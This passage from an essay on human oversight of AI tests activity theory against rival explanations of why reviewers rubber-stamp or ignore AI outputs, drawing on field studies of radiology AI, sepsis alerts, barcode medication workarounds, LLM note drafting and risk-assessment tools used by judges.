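The objection is much weaker if a researcher predicts what reviewers will do before observing them. To do that, the researcher first has to describe how long a proper check takes and how long reviewers have, who can change an output, what happens to a correction, and what else the reviewer must deliver. This description also avoids the problem of choosing a category, since a shortfall of 52 minutes a day is the same whether the analyst files the schedule under rules or division of labor. The predictions that follow are inferences from the theory.

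Activity theory implies that similar people with similar tools should review differently under different work arrangements. Two clinics might use the same scribe and hire doctors with the same training, but one allows three minutes for each note and the other 50 seconds. The theory predicts that a smaller share of errors will get through in the first clinic, but almost any account of human behavior implies that people check less when they have less time. A harder test would keep the time and penalties equal and vary whether doctors hear that their corrections mattered. In one clinic, a nurse who uses the notes would tell them, while in the other, corrections would go into the record and the doctors would hear nothing more. Leont'ev's example of the hunt implies that checking should be better where reviewers can see that someone is using the result. If the detection rate is the same in both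 clinics, that counts against the theory.

Workplaces also attract different people. Careful doctors may choose the slower clinic, so the best comparison is between the same people before and after they move from one working arrangement to another.

The second prediction is that workarounds will appear where two demands cannot both be met, and that they will relieve the conflict. As Warmington summarizes Engeström's account, people begin to question and depart from established norms as a system's contradictions get worse. Warmington also borrows from the philosopher Roy Bhaskar the idea that a contradiction is a bind in which satisfying one end comes at the expense of another. That definition is strict enough to check. A nurse who must enter a considered reason for dismissing each alert and also give a drug on time is in a bind if there are too many alerts to do both. If the nurse types the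 same stock reason every time, the software accepts it and the patient gets the drug.

If the hospital stops requiring a reason, or cuts the number of alerts, the stock reasons should mostly disappear. The prediction fails if nurses on quiet wards type them just as often, because then the habit is only a way to save effort. It also fails if the workaround is unrelated to the clash the researcher named beforehand.

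All of this applies whether or not the workaround is good for patients. Nielsen and Klitmøller (2019), in *Expansive and restricted learning*, criticize Engeström for dividing learning into a kind that creates something new and a kind that only reproduces what exists. They worry that ready-made "good" and "bad" categories hide the contradictions an analyst should study. A researcher who has already decided that workarounds are misconduct or innovation runs the same risk.

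Finally, changing the arrangement should change the reviewing in the direction the researcher predicted. If the clinic removes the four extra appointments, the doctors should catch more errors, and if it restores them, the doctors should catch fewer. Measures that leave the clash in place, such as a reminder email or a training day, should have little lasting effect. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a workplace where reviewers get enough time, real authority and news of what their corrections achieved, but still miss the errors they missed before.

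The measure has to be error detection, not the number of edits. The change also needs to last beyond the first weeks, when people may check more carefully because they know someone is studying them.

### Rubber-stamping or disregard

Activity theory, as published, does not predict when a reviewer will approve an AI's output unread and when the reviewer will ignore it. The same shortage of time can lead to either. The theory can predict which will happen only with an extra assumption about what the reviewer has to hand over at the end.

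If the AI's output becomes the final product once approved, like a drafted visit note that can be accepted with one click, the quickest way for a reviewer to finish is to approve it. If the reviewer has to produce a separate judgment and the AI's output is extra reading, the quickest way is to skip it. A radiologist who must write a report anyway, for example, saves time by not studying the AI's marks. Requiring reviewers to give a reason for disagreeing with the AI should also encourage approval, while requiring a reason for agreeing should encourage them to decide without it.

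A hospital could test this by changing one step. If it stops showing radiologists the AI's marks beside the scan and instead gives them a report the AI has already filled in, the same radiologists using the same system should go from disregarding its output to rubber-stamping it.

Most of that reasoning concerns effort, and an economist would reach it without activity theory. Activity theory adds the history of the work. It implies that professionals will disregard AI more when it takes over work their profession has long treated as its own, even if using the AI's answer would be quicker. This is consistent with the resistance to AI prescribing that Afshari-Mofrad and Abedini found among physicians. The addition is modest, and the prediction would be wrong if doctors pressed for time accepted an AI's treatment advice as readily as its summaries.

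### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

The most familiar rival explanation is limited attention. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" drew on older research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch closely for rare events for much more than half an hour. Reviewing a good AI system is this kind of task, because the system's errors are rare. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions, makes those errors even harder to catch.

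In a 2010 review that brought the two lines of research together, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both problems come from how people allocate attention, that they affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and practice do not reliably remove them. On this account, review should decline in much the same way wherever the AI is usually right and errors are rare, even with good managers and a reasonable schedule. Breaks might help, and so might planting errors so that reviewers see them more often.

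Attention depends partly on the workplace. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, so the attention explanation, like activity theory, predicts worse review in a busier clinic. The two explanations differ about a reviewer who has plenty of time and no other tasks. Activity theory gives no reason to expect that reviewer to fail unless some other conflict is present, whereas Bainbridge's argument implies that failure is likely.

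Limited attention also explains less about the other failures. A tired reviewer may approve a draft unread, but it takes thought to re-enter a client's answers to get a better result, or to choose a nearly right category because the right one sends the post back.

### When checking pays the reviewer

A second rival starts from costs and benefits to the reviewer. Under the incentive rule, a reviewer checks an output when

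error probability × chance of catching the error × loss to the reviewer > cost of checking

The loss is what the reviewer personally loses when an error gets through, measured most simply in time. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, a proper check catches 80% of those errors, and a missed one takes the doctor 30 minutes of phone calls and corrections. A check saves the doctor 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average, but it takes three minutes, so the doctor doesn't check.

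The check is worth the time it takes only if one of the numbers changes a good deal. With the others fixed, the share of bad drafts would have to exceed 12.5%, the loss would have to exceed 75 minutes, or the check would have to take less than 1.2 minutes. A more accurate AI makes checking less worthwhile. If only 1% of drafts contain an error, a check is worth about 14 seconds (0.24 minutes).

The rule can also explain skimming. A 10-second look at the medication list might catch 15% of the errors. That is worth 0.05 × 0.15 × 30 = 0.225 minutes, or 13.5 seconds, which is more than the look takes. Under the rule, the doctor in the invented clinic is therefore right to skim, even though the full check isn't worth the time.

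The rule counts only what the reviewer gains or loses. If the same error takes up ten hours of the patient's and other staff's time, a check saves everyone combined an average of 24 minutes, eight times as long as the check takes. The clinic should therefore want the doctor to check, even though the doctor has no selfish reason to do so. Australia's Robodebt staff were in a similar position, since most of the harm fell on people outside the office.

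The incentive explanation and activity theory overlap a great deal, since a schedule affects the burden of a check and a division of labor affects who bears the loss. They differ most clearly over penalties. If the clinic fines doctors for missed errors, raising the loss to 90 minutes, a check becomes worth 3.6 minutes, and under the simple rule the doctor should start checking. But the clinic still allows 20 minutes for checks that take 72, so activity theory implies that many doctors will look for a way to appear to have checked, for instance by leaving each draft open on the screen while they do something else. A defender of the incentive rule can answer that the rule should also count the hour of unpaid overtime that checking now requires. That answer is fair if the defender counts the overtime before seeing the result.

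They also predict different timing. A reviewer who calculates should respond as soon as the numbers change. If checking has become an operation in Leont'ev's sense, the reviewer should continue the old routine until something interrupts it.

The incentive rule does not easily explain the office cleaners, who did more than their instructions required and suffered stress as a result. Counting a bad conscience as part of the reviewer's loss could make the rule fit, but an analyst who may add any feeling to the loss after the fact can explain every outcome. Critics find the same fault in activity theory.

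### Oversight as display and as a place to put blame

The other two rival explanations concern the organization's reasons for having a reviewer. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and keep those procedures loosely connected to daily work so that it can continue undisturbed. Ben Green made a similar argument about government algorithms in 2022. Green holds that people mostly cannot do the oversight that policies require, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable.

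If review is mainly for display, the organization will record that a review took place but take little interest in what it found. It will rarely plant errors to test reviewers or measure how many errors they catch, because a bad result would make the oversight look weak. It will keep a review that catches nothing as long as regulators and customers are satisfied. More outside scrutiny should bring longer forms and more signatures before it brings more time for reading.

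Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a different function, absorbing blame. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organization behind it. This explanation implies that reviewers will have more formal responsibility than power to change anything, and that after a failure the organization will discipline or retrain the reviewer but leave the AI and the workload unchanged.

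Blame is less useful for predicting whether reviewers check. Under the incentive rule, someone who expects to be blamed has more to lose personally and might check more. But they might instead spend the time protecting themselves, such as by writing on every note that software drafted it.

Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making) links display and blame to ordinary management. Goldenfein argues that laws requiring oversight give managers a way to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. These laws do so differently depending on whether they treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input". Each form creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organization that controls the automation. Goldenfein also criticizes researchers who draw general conclusions about oversight from highly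 stylized experiments, a criticism that applies to much of the evidence on automation bias.

Activity theory can accommodate both of these explanations. If management is a separate activity system, as Engeström proposed, then its object can be a presentable audit record or protection from lawsuits, and the reviewer receives rules that serve that object. This makes the theory broader, but evidence of display or blame then doesn't favor it over the narrower explanations. It gains support only when it correctly predicts something the narrower explanation leaves open, such as where workarounds will appear.

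### Where the explanations agree and differ

Several of these explanations can be true of the same workplace. A hospital might appoint a reviewer to satisfy a regulator, set a schedule that leaves the reviewer worse off for checking, and then blame the reviewer for a lapse of attention. Activity theory, the incentive account and the attention account all predict that review gets worse as workload rises, so a study showing only that busy reviewers miss more errors is not evidence for one over the others. Activity theory and the incentive account also both predict that giving reviewers more time should help. The last column of the table lists findings that would distinguish the explanations.

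| Explanation | Similar people and tools, different arrangements | Workarounds | After the arrangement changes | Finding that would favor it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity theory | Review differs, even with equal time and penalties | Appear where demands clash, and fade when the clash ends | Detection changes if the clash ends; reminders alone do little | Detection rises when reviewers learn that someone uses their corrections, with time and penalties unchanged |
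| Automation bias and vigilance loss | Review is similar wherever workload and error rates are similar | Largely unexplained | Breaks and fewer competing tasks help; more authority does not | Detection stays low despite ample time, authority and feedback |
| Incentives | Review differs where the reviewer's costs or losses differ | Appear wherever a shortcut is cheaper, with or without a clash | Review changes as soon as costs or losses do | A change in penalties alone changes detection promptly |
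| Display of legitimacy | Procedures follow outside expectations more than the risk of error | Managers tolerate them while the records look complete | Paperwork changes more than detection | The organization keeps a review that it knows catches almost nothing |
| Place for blame | Responsibility differs from place to place; detection may not | Managers tolerate them until harm occurs, then treat them as misconduct | Reviewers gain responsibility without gaining control | After a failure, the organization punishes the reviewer and leaves the system and workload alone |

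## Field observation in hospitals

A hospital's software can record that a radiologist opened an AI result at 10:42 and signed the report at 10:43, but not whether the radiologist studied the result or just clicked past it. An ethnographer, a researcher who spends months among people at work, can sit next to the radiologist, watch the screen and ask what they did with the result.

Observation also picks up practices that people leave out or deny when asked. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, observed nurses during 91 shifts on six wards of two Australian hospitals. They mapped the official steps for giving a drug with the electronic medication system, then used the map to spot departures. Some nurses denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw.

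Fieldwork covers few sites, and people may be more careful when an observer is present. The observer also rarely knows which of the AI's outputs were wrong, so fieldwork can show whether reviewers inspect an output, but seldom what share of the errors they catch.

### Three radiology departments

One of the main questions in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) was what happens after the click. The researchers spent ten months in 2019 at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They watched 40 radiologists in three departments for more than 500 hours, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews.

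The departments used three different AI tools, all of which ran on neural networks, had good published accuracy and gave no reasons for their results. The radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In every department, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Chest | Breast | Pediatric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age, for children with delayed growth or puberty |
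| Images | CT scan in thin slices, with adjustable contrast and several views | Eight mammogram images, sometimes ultrasound | One x-ray of the hand and wrist |
| Hardest part | Finding every nodule | Judging whether an abnormality is malignant | Little; radiologists saw it as a simple comparison |
| AI output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes over suspected cancers | An age in years and months, already entered in the report |
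| Usual response | Examine it, then accept or reject it | Glance at it, then dismiss it | Look at the same x-ray again, then keep the original answer |

Only the chest radiologists regularly used the AI's results. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". In one case the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged. After examining them, he added two to the diagnosis and rejected the third. When the AI results would not load, another radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, put the case aside, and reluctantly finished it without the results.

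The breast radiologists also opened the AI's results but mostly dismissed them. One described "blowing off" many of the marks because the tool picked up normal scarring and harmless calcium deposits. They also gave little weight to the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, since, as one explained, nobody could cancel a biopsy just because the software had found nothing.

In pediatrics, the radiologists had looked forward to using their tool, since they thought of bone age as the sort of pattern matching that computers do well. They matched each x-ray to a textbook with one standard image for each year of age, but the AI gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. None of them could say how anyone would get such a figure. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, and the AI estimated it at close to 10. She compared the x-ray with the textbook again, found nothing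 new and kept her answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues say in their summary that these two groups either ignored the AI or accepted it without much thought. Nearly all the cases they describe are of radiologists ignoring it, so the study is good evidence of disregard but weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

The study also does not show that disregarding the AI harmed anyone, because the researchers had no long-term patient outcomes to compare with the decisions. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back for more images of an area that the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. If that judgment was right, taking the AI more seriously might have spared the patient a second visit.

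### Why only the chest radiologists examined the AI's results

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors, which they leave for others to test: whether the AI could reduce the radiologist's doubt, how much time pressure the radiologist faced, and how much other material they could use to check the AI's answer.

All three favored the chest department. Its radiologists worried most about missing a nodule, and a circle on the scan showed them where to look. A CT scan also holds so much detail that a second look can reveal something new. They were busy too, but thought the search was worth the time.

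In breast imaging, the marks were less useful because the harder question was whether an abnormality was malignant, and a shape on the image didn't show why it might be. On a typical day, each radiologist assessed over 100 patients and spent less than three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added at least an hour and 40 minutes. Poor images are a less convincing explanation in this department, because its radiologists could zoom in, compare earlier mammograms and read the patient's history.

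They are a better explanation in pediatrics, where the radiologist had one x-ray and a book. The radiologist had little doubt for the AI to reduce and could only look again at the same material. Software existed that could highlight the parts of the x-ray that had most influenced the AI's answer, but the hospital had not installed it.

Lebovitz and colleagues didn't use activity theory. They worked from theories about how people and technologies shape each other in use, so any activity-theory account of their findings is a reinterpretation. Activity theory does predict that similar people with similar tools will review differently under different working arrangements, and that is roughly what happened. The radiologists worked for the same hospital, and Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences between departments in their attitudes to AI. But the departments differed in the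 diseases and types of image they handled as well as in workload, so the study can't show how much the working arrangements mattered.

Examining the tool's marks took time that radiologists in the breast department did not have, which an activity theorist could describe as a clash between the tool and the schedule. The same clash existed in the chest department, where the radiologists were also under strong pressure to work quickly but examined the marks anyway. The clash could therefore explain the difference only if it was sufficiently worse in breast imaging, and the study reports the average time per case only for breast imaging.

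The incentive account explains the observations at least as well as activity theory, with fewer concepts. One chest radiologist said of examining the AI's marks, "It's worth the extra time in my mind." A breast radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it." The chest tool sometimes found a real nodule that its user had missed, while the breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks that were seldom informative. On this evidence, the explanation by Lebovitz and colleagues is better than the activity-theory one because it identifies which features of the task mattered, while activity theory mostly renames them.

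Activity theory is more useful for a question that the Urbanside study doesn't pursue: why would a department keep a tool that its radiologists ignore? According to an endnote in the study, the US government required insurers in 2003 to pay for the use of AI in breast screening, and breast imaging centers then bought such tools widely. In the theory's terms, the tool could have exchange value for the hospital, which can bill for it, even if it has little use value for the person reading the mammogram. That would also fit the view of oversight as display. This explanation is a guess about Urbanside, because the study does not say why the hospital bought the tool or what it earned from it.

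In the pediatric department, radiologists usually replaced the bone-age tool's answer, even though the tool put it straight into the report and leaving it there would have been quickest. They may have done so because they had already formed an opinion and changing one number takes almost no effort. Even so, their behavior does not fit the simple version of the idea that people rubber-stamp when approving is the quickest way to finish.

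Automation bias does not explain much either, because these radiologists, if anything, relied on the AI too little. Having to decide before seeing the AI's answer may have protected them from this bias, but experiments would need to test that. Vigilance research also fits this case poorly, because it deals mainly with systems that are nearly always right, and these tools disagreed with their users most of the time.

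A hospital could test these explanations by giving breast radiologists five minutes per case. If they started to examine the marks, the schedule was the obstacle, but if they still dismissed them, the marks were probably not worth examining.

### Sepsis alerts and the rank of nurses

In the radiology departments, the person who saw the AI's output also made the decision. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina split those jobs between a nurse and a doctor when it introduced Sepsis Watch. This deep-learning system estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

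*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by the team that developed and evaluated Sepsis Watch, describes an earlier warning system that sent pop-ups to busy clinicians. For some high-risk patients it produced more than 100 a day, and staff canceled 86% of the notifications. The team therefore gave the Sepsis Watch alerts to rapid response nurses, who specialize in patients who are getting worse. A nurse watched the scores on an iPad and phoned the emergency doctor about every patient the system rated as high-risk or septic. The nurse was not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis, and could not clear a patient from the list before speaking to the doctor.

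Nurses phoned senior doctors to ask whether they had overlooked sepsis in patients whom a computer had rated high-risk. Nurses do not usually make such calls, and these nurses could not explain the computer's score. Only about one in five of the patients rated high-risk had sepsis or would develop it. Doctors sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, recalled that when doctors asked why a patient needed attention, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

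*Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines how the hospital staff coped. It argues that a new technology breaks existing social arrangements, which somebody then has to repair. At Duke, nurses did most of the repairs. Data & Society, which published the report, describes them as mediating between ranks and doing emotional labor, because they had to think about how to present a risk score to a doctor. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains that they also drew on what they knew about the team's schedules.

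One of the nurses' repairs changed the procedure. They began leaving the app to read the patient's full chart before phoning, so they could describe the whole clinical picture and answer questions. Sendak and colleagues had not designed this step. Over time the nurses became skilled at assessing sepsis remotely, which they had previously done mostly in person.

Activity theory explains this case better than the radiology one. It predicts workarounds where people can't meet two demands at once, as the nurses couldn't. They had to persuade doctors to consider sepsis, and doctors expected clinical reasons, but the official procedure gave the nurses only a score. Reading the chart gave them reasons. It also made them second reviewers of the AI, although the hospital had assigned that judgment to the doctor. A cost-benefit account can explain why a nurse would prepare for an awkward call, but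 activity theory points to the division of labor that made the call awkward.

However, Elish and Watkins also identified rank and hidden work as central, without using activity theory. No one tested whether nurses would stop reading charts if the app supplied reasons, which is the harder half of the prediction.

The move from pop-ups to phone calls does not clearly support another prediction, that changing the arrangement changes the reviewing, because the hospital changed the model at the same time. Also, neither the cancellation rate of the old system nor the interviews about the new one show how many errors people caught. Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and became better at judging it later. That is the opposite of a slide into rubber-stamping, but the many false alarms gave staff frequent reminders that the model could be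 wrong.

The study draws on 27 interviews and just over 30 hours of observation. Most of its authors helped build the system, but an outside funder paid for the anthropologist's part, which makes the account of the nurses' work more credible.

Repair does not always turn out this well. Bailey and colleagues (2020) observed two English hospitals that had introduced an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury. They found that coordinating work around the algorithm could crowd out care, leaving the organization oriented toward the algorithm instead of people. In activity theory's terms, the alert had replaced the patient as the object. Ruckenstein, in *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, draws on discussions with Finnish doctors about Apotti, a data platform that is not itself an AI reviewer's tool. The doctors kept making corrective clicks and small fixes to their workflow without ever restoring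 a stable way of working, which suggests a contradiction in activity theory's sense.

Alerts can also go wrong when senior staff pass them down as orders. In *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, 2026), the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. When an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her failing kidneys might not cope with the fluid. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway. A doctor overheard the argument and instead ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure.

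This is Hart's account of a single event, and the hospital would not discuss it. Still, the two hospitals used their alerts very differently. At Duke an alert led to a conversation with someone who could say no, while in Nevada it led to an order. The person in Nevada who noticed the problem had the least authority to stop it.

*Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026) reports focus groups in which 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul discussed scenarios involving AI. The nurses considered AI advice useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, found that those most resistant to AI felt least able to speak up safely in their teams. The survey measured what nurses intended to do, and it can't show whether feeling unable to speak up safely causes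 resistance.

### Barcodes and workarounds

The classic study of workarounds in hospitals, by Koppel and colleagues (2008), predates most of this technology. It examined barcode systems for giving drugs, in which the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the software warns of a mismatch. The check is simple and uses no AI, but the nurse still has to choose between following it and working around it.

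Koppel and colleagues observed nurses using barcode medication systems, interviewed staff, took part in a hospital's own risk analysis and examined logs of overridden alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (2011). The study covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 drug administrations, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*. It identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients and 10.3% of the drugs they charted.

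Some nurses skipped steps, such as scanning the patient's wristband. Others performed the steps in a way that defeated their purpose. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* describes nurses who stuck copies of patients' barcodes on a computer cart, or scanned drugs for several patients in advance and carried them around together. If a nurse scans a copy on the cart, the software registers the right patient even when the nurse is standing beside the wrong one. The record looks correct, so only someone in the room could notice the problem.

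This may help explain why observers report much higher numbers than appear in override logs. In Dutch hospitals, researchers watched almost 6,000 drug administrations and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of them, according to Patient Safety Solutions. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports that they collected the data by disguised observation in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The 62.7% figure is not directly comparable with Koppel's 10.3%, which counts only overridden alerts and comes from another country.

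The causes of workarounds that Koppel identified support the prediction that workarounds appear where demands conflict. Patients chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands, some drugs had no barcode, batteries failed, wireless connections dropped, and emergencies left no time. In each case the nurse had to scan a barcode and give the patient a drug, but could not easily do both.

But many of these are ordinary problems, such as a battery that needs replacing, and can be explained without a theory of contradictions. A contradiction is more plausible where the same problem keeps returning, as it will when patients wash with paper wristbands on, or when a unit with a scanning rule regularly has emergencies. Koppel and colleagues blamed shortcomings in the systems' design and in how hospitals fitted them into the work, and those shortcomings are enough to explain most of their list. A stronger test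 would be to fix one cause and see whether only its workarounds disappear.

Most of the nurses Debono and colleagues studied described a conflict between following policy and being a good nurse, who is quick, attentive to the patient and helpful to colleagues. They saw workarounds both as the mark of an expert and as unsafe rule-breaking. This closely resembles what Engeström and Sannino call a dilemma. Debono and colleagues also point out that nurses are so used to solving problems by themselves that they may not recognize the solution as a departure from the rules, which explains why they might sincerely deny a workaround.

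### Rewriting notes for a language model

Clinicians using AI that writes have found a new kind of workaround: they change what they enter into the software. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, studied a pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation center in Ontario. The center is not a hospital, and the study relied on 30 interviews with 20 clinicians rather than observation of their work. But ten of the clinicians were interviewed both before and after trying the software, and they described their own steps in unusual detail.

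Occupational therapists at the center take rough notes during a session and later turn them into a formal record with four headings: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The pilot used a language model for that conversion. The therapists used Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then a smaller model that the center's technical team had trained on thousands of old records. Few therapists keep their rough notes, so the team used another model to generate rough notes to match the finished records.

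Therapists' real rough notes varied widely. Some therapists wrote full sentences and others used symbols. Those who worked in classrooms often wrote almost nothing and relied on memory. Many therapists did not trust the model with notes like these, so they wrote a more polished set just for the software. Some wrote a nearly finished record and pasted it in, so the model only formatted it and often saved them no time.

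The therapists had good reason to be wary. One found that the model changed "anxious" to a statement that the child had anxiety, a diagnosis that an occupational therapist can't make. Another said that both models dropped her recommendations. Therapists moved misplaced text back under the right headings, and one edited everything into her usual format. Another stopped using the tool for half to three-quarters of her notes because she didn't have the energy to fix another draft.

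Kupferschmidt and colleagues explain this as a poor fit between the people, the task and the technology. In activity theory, much the same problem would be a clash between demands. Several therapists felt pressure to use the tool, their professional college held them responsible for accurate records, and they had little time. Writing the record first satisfied the center and the college but used up the time the tool was meant to save. Abandoning the tool saved that time. The prediction that workarounds relieve a clash is therefore only partly right here, because one common workaround shifted the burden onto the therapist.

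The theory is better at explaining why the pilot disappointed people. It predicts little lasting benefit from a change that doesn't resolve the main conflict, and several therapists said that writing the notes had never been the main problem. One complained of filling in a pre-assessment form, a formal note and a consent form that all recorded the same interaction. Another blamed "the amount of things we have to do". Even if therapists could write one of those documents faster, they would still have to complete the others. A simpler explanation is that the models made too many mistakes. A pilot with better models and the same forms would help show which explanation matters more.

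Ambient scribes need no rough notes, but someone still has to check the draft. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, doctors reported that the software reduced their workload, but they disliked the long notes and the editing they required. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), which draws on clinicians' online accounts, found that clinicians often spent the saved time reviewing the output. The invented clinic's manager overlooked this. But these findings come from clinicians' own reports, and people who say they review every draft may be no more reliable than the nurses who said they never used workarounds.

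## Field observation in courts, law offices and public casework

Fieldwork in courts and public agencies can't measure a detection rate, the share of AI errors that people catch, because observers can't establish which risk scores were wrong. A score forecasts what a defendant will do after leaving court, so a judge who doubts it has nothing to inspect, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can zoom in on the scan. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. Even a rearrest doesn't prove a low score wrong, because a low-risk defendant still has some chance of being rearrested.

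### Newsrooms, courts and police

Angèle Christin, a communication researcher at Stanford, compared journalists with court staff. She observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, then studied one French and three American criminal courts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Her interviewees included reporters, editors, judges, defense attorneys and probation officers.

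Newsroom managers had ordered software such as Chartbeat, which tracks how many people read each article and for how long, for every employee's computer. Some writers didn't use it, a few of them on principle. In the courts, many judges and prosecutors ignored the tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and some openly criticized them. A former prosecutor said that the output is only as good as the input, and "the input is controversial". Managers in both fields still described their organizations as data-driven.

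The newsrooms are a useful comparison because reporters lack a judge's legal independence. They work for the managers who bought the software, yet some still ignored it. Stanford News does not report how many people in either field did so.

Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, combined fieldwork from a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. In both places, staff resisted predictive tools by foot-dragging, which meant putting off and minimizing their use. They also resisted through data obfuscation, which Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, explains as manipulating a system's data to make it useless. Police and legal staff resented the tools because they feared losing their skills and coming under closer surveillance by managers. Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* describes how the same shift to data analysis let Los Angeles Police Department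 officers monitor far more members of the public than before.

Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization instead of removing it. Pruss found some support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers had wide discretion in preparing the background reports that judges read. In one county, the reports recommended a sentence. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, cites earlier research in which court officers adjusted the inputs until a tool's output came closer to their own view. If a judge then follows that score, the judge is agreeing with the officer who filled in the form, although the record shows agreement with an algorithm.

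### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. It adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions, giving a total from 0 to 18. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The judge never sees the total. If it is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report on the defendant's background. The state hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

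Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former staff of the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, which developed the tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Others called it "useless" or "a non-thing". In its own analysis, the commission found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

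Researchers often explain such behavior by distrust of algorithms or fear of deskilling, and Pruss checked both explanations against the interviews. Some judges expressed these feelings. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and about half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. But distrust usually came up only when Pruss probed for other concerns. A slim majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Only one of the four judges who championed such tools said they regularly consulted this tool. No one was using it to monitor the judges.

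Pruss found a better explanation in how the courts and the commission worked. Judges had settled habits about when to order a presentence report, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed the most controversial features, including the score, after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile public testimonies. Only a prompt to order a presentence report remained, and judges did not want to order the reports more often.

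Many judges also barely knew the tool existed. One had wondered whether its advice would arrive in an email or "a winter weather alert". Another phoned a supervising judge during the interview because they did not believe their county used it. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training campaign, but training had other problems too. One judge had an online course running in the background while talking to Pruss.

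Ignoring the advice may have been the right decision. A presentence report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one could keep a low-risk defendant with a minor charge in jail weeks longer. Probation officers had received no extra resources and feared a large increase in requests.

This evidence comes from interviews, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. Those who agreed were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their lack of interest in this one more convincing. Pruss has also campaigned against such technology in criminal justice and designed the questions with help from members of a group that opposes life imprisonment. That could have shaped the interviews, but it can't explain the commission's own figures.

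The tool did satisfy a 2010 state law that required one. This fits the view of oversight as display, except that people exercised real judgment and used the algorithm for show.

### Judges who used a score selectively

Judges deciding whether to release someone before trial have more use for a score because they have little information or time. Hearings in the four large urban courts that Esthappan studied commonly lasted about five minutes. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to such hearings, in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

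A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia went against both high and low scores. She described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. Garcia ordered the client detained because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account.

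Judge Brown usually looked for the reason behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. But he found scores most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file, and then he went straight to the number. This is the closest any of these judges came to describing rubber-stamping.

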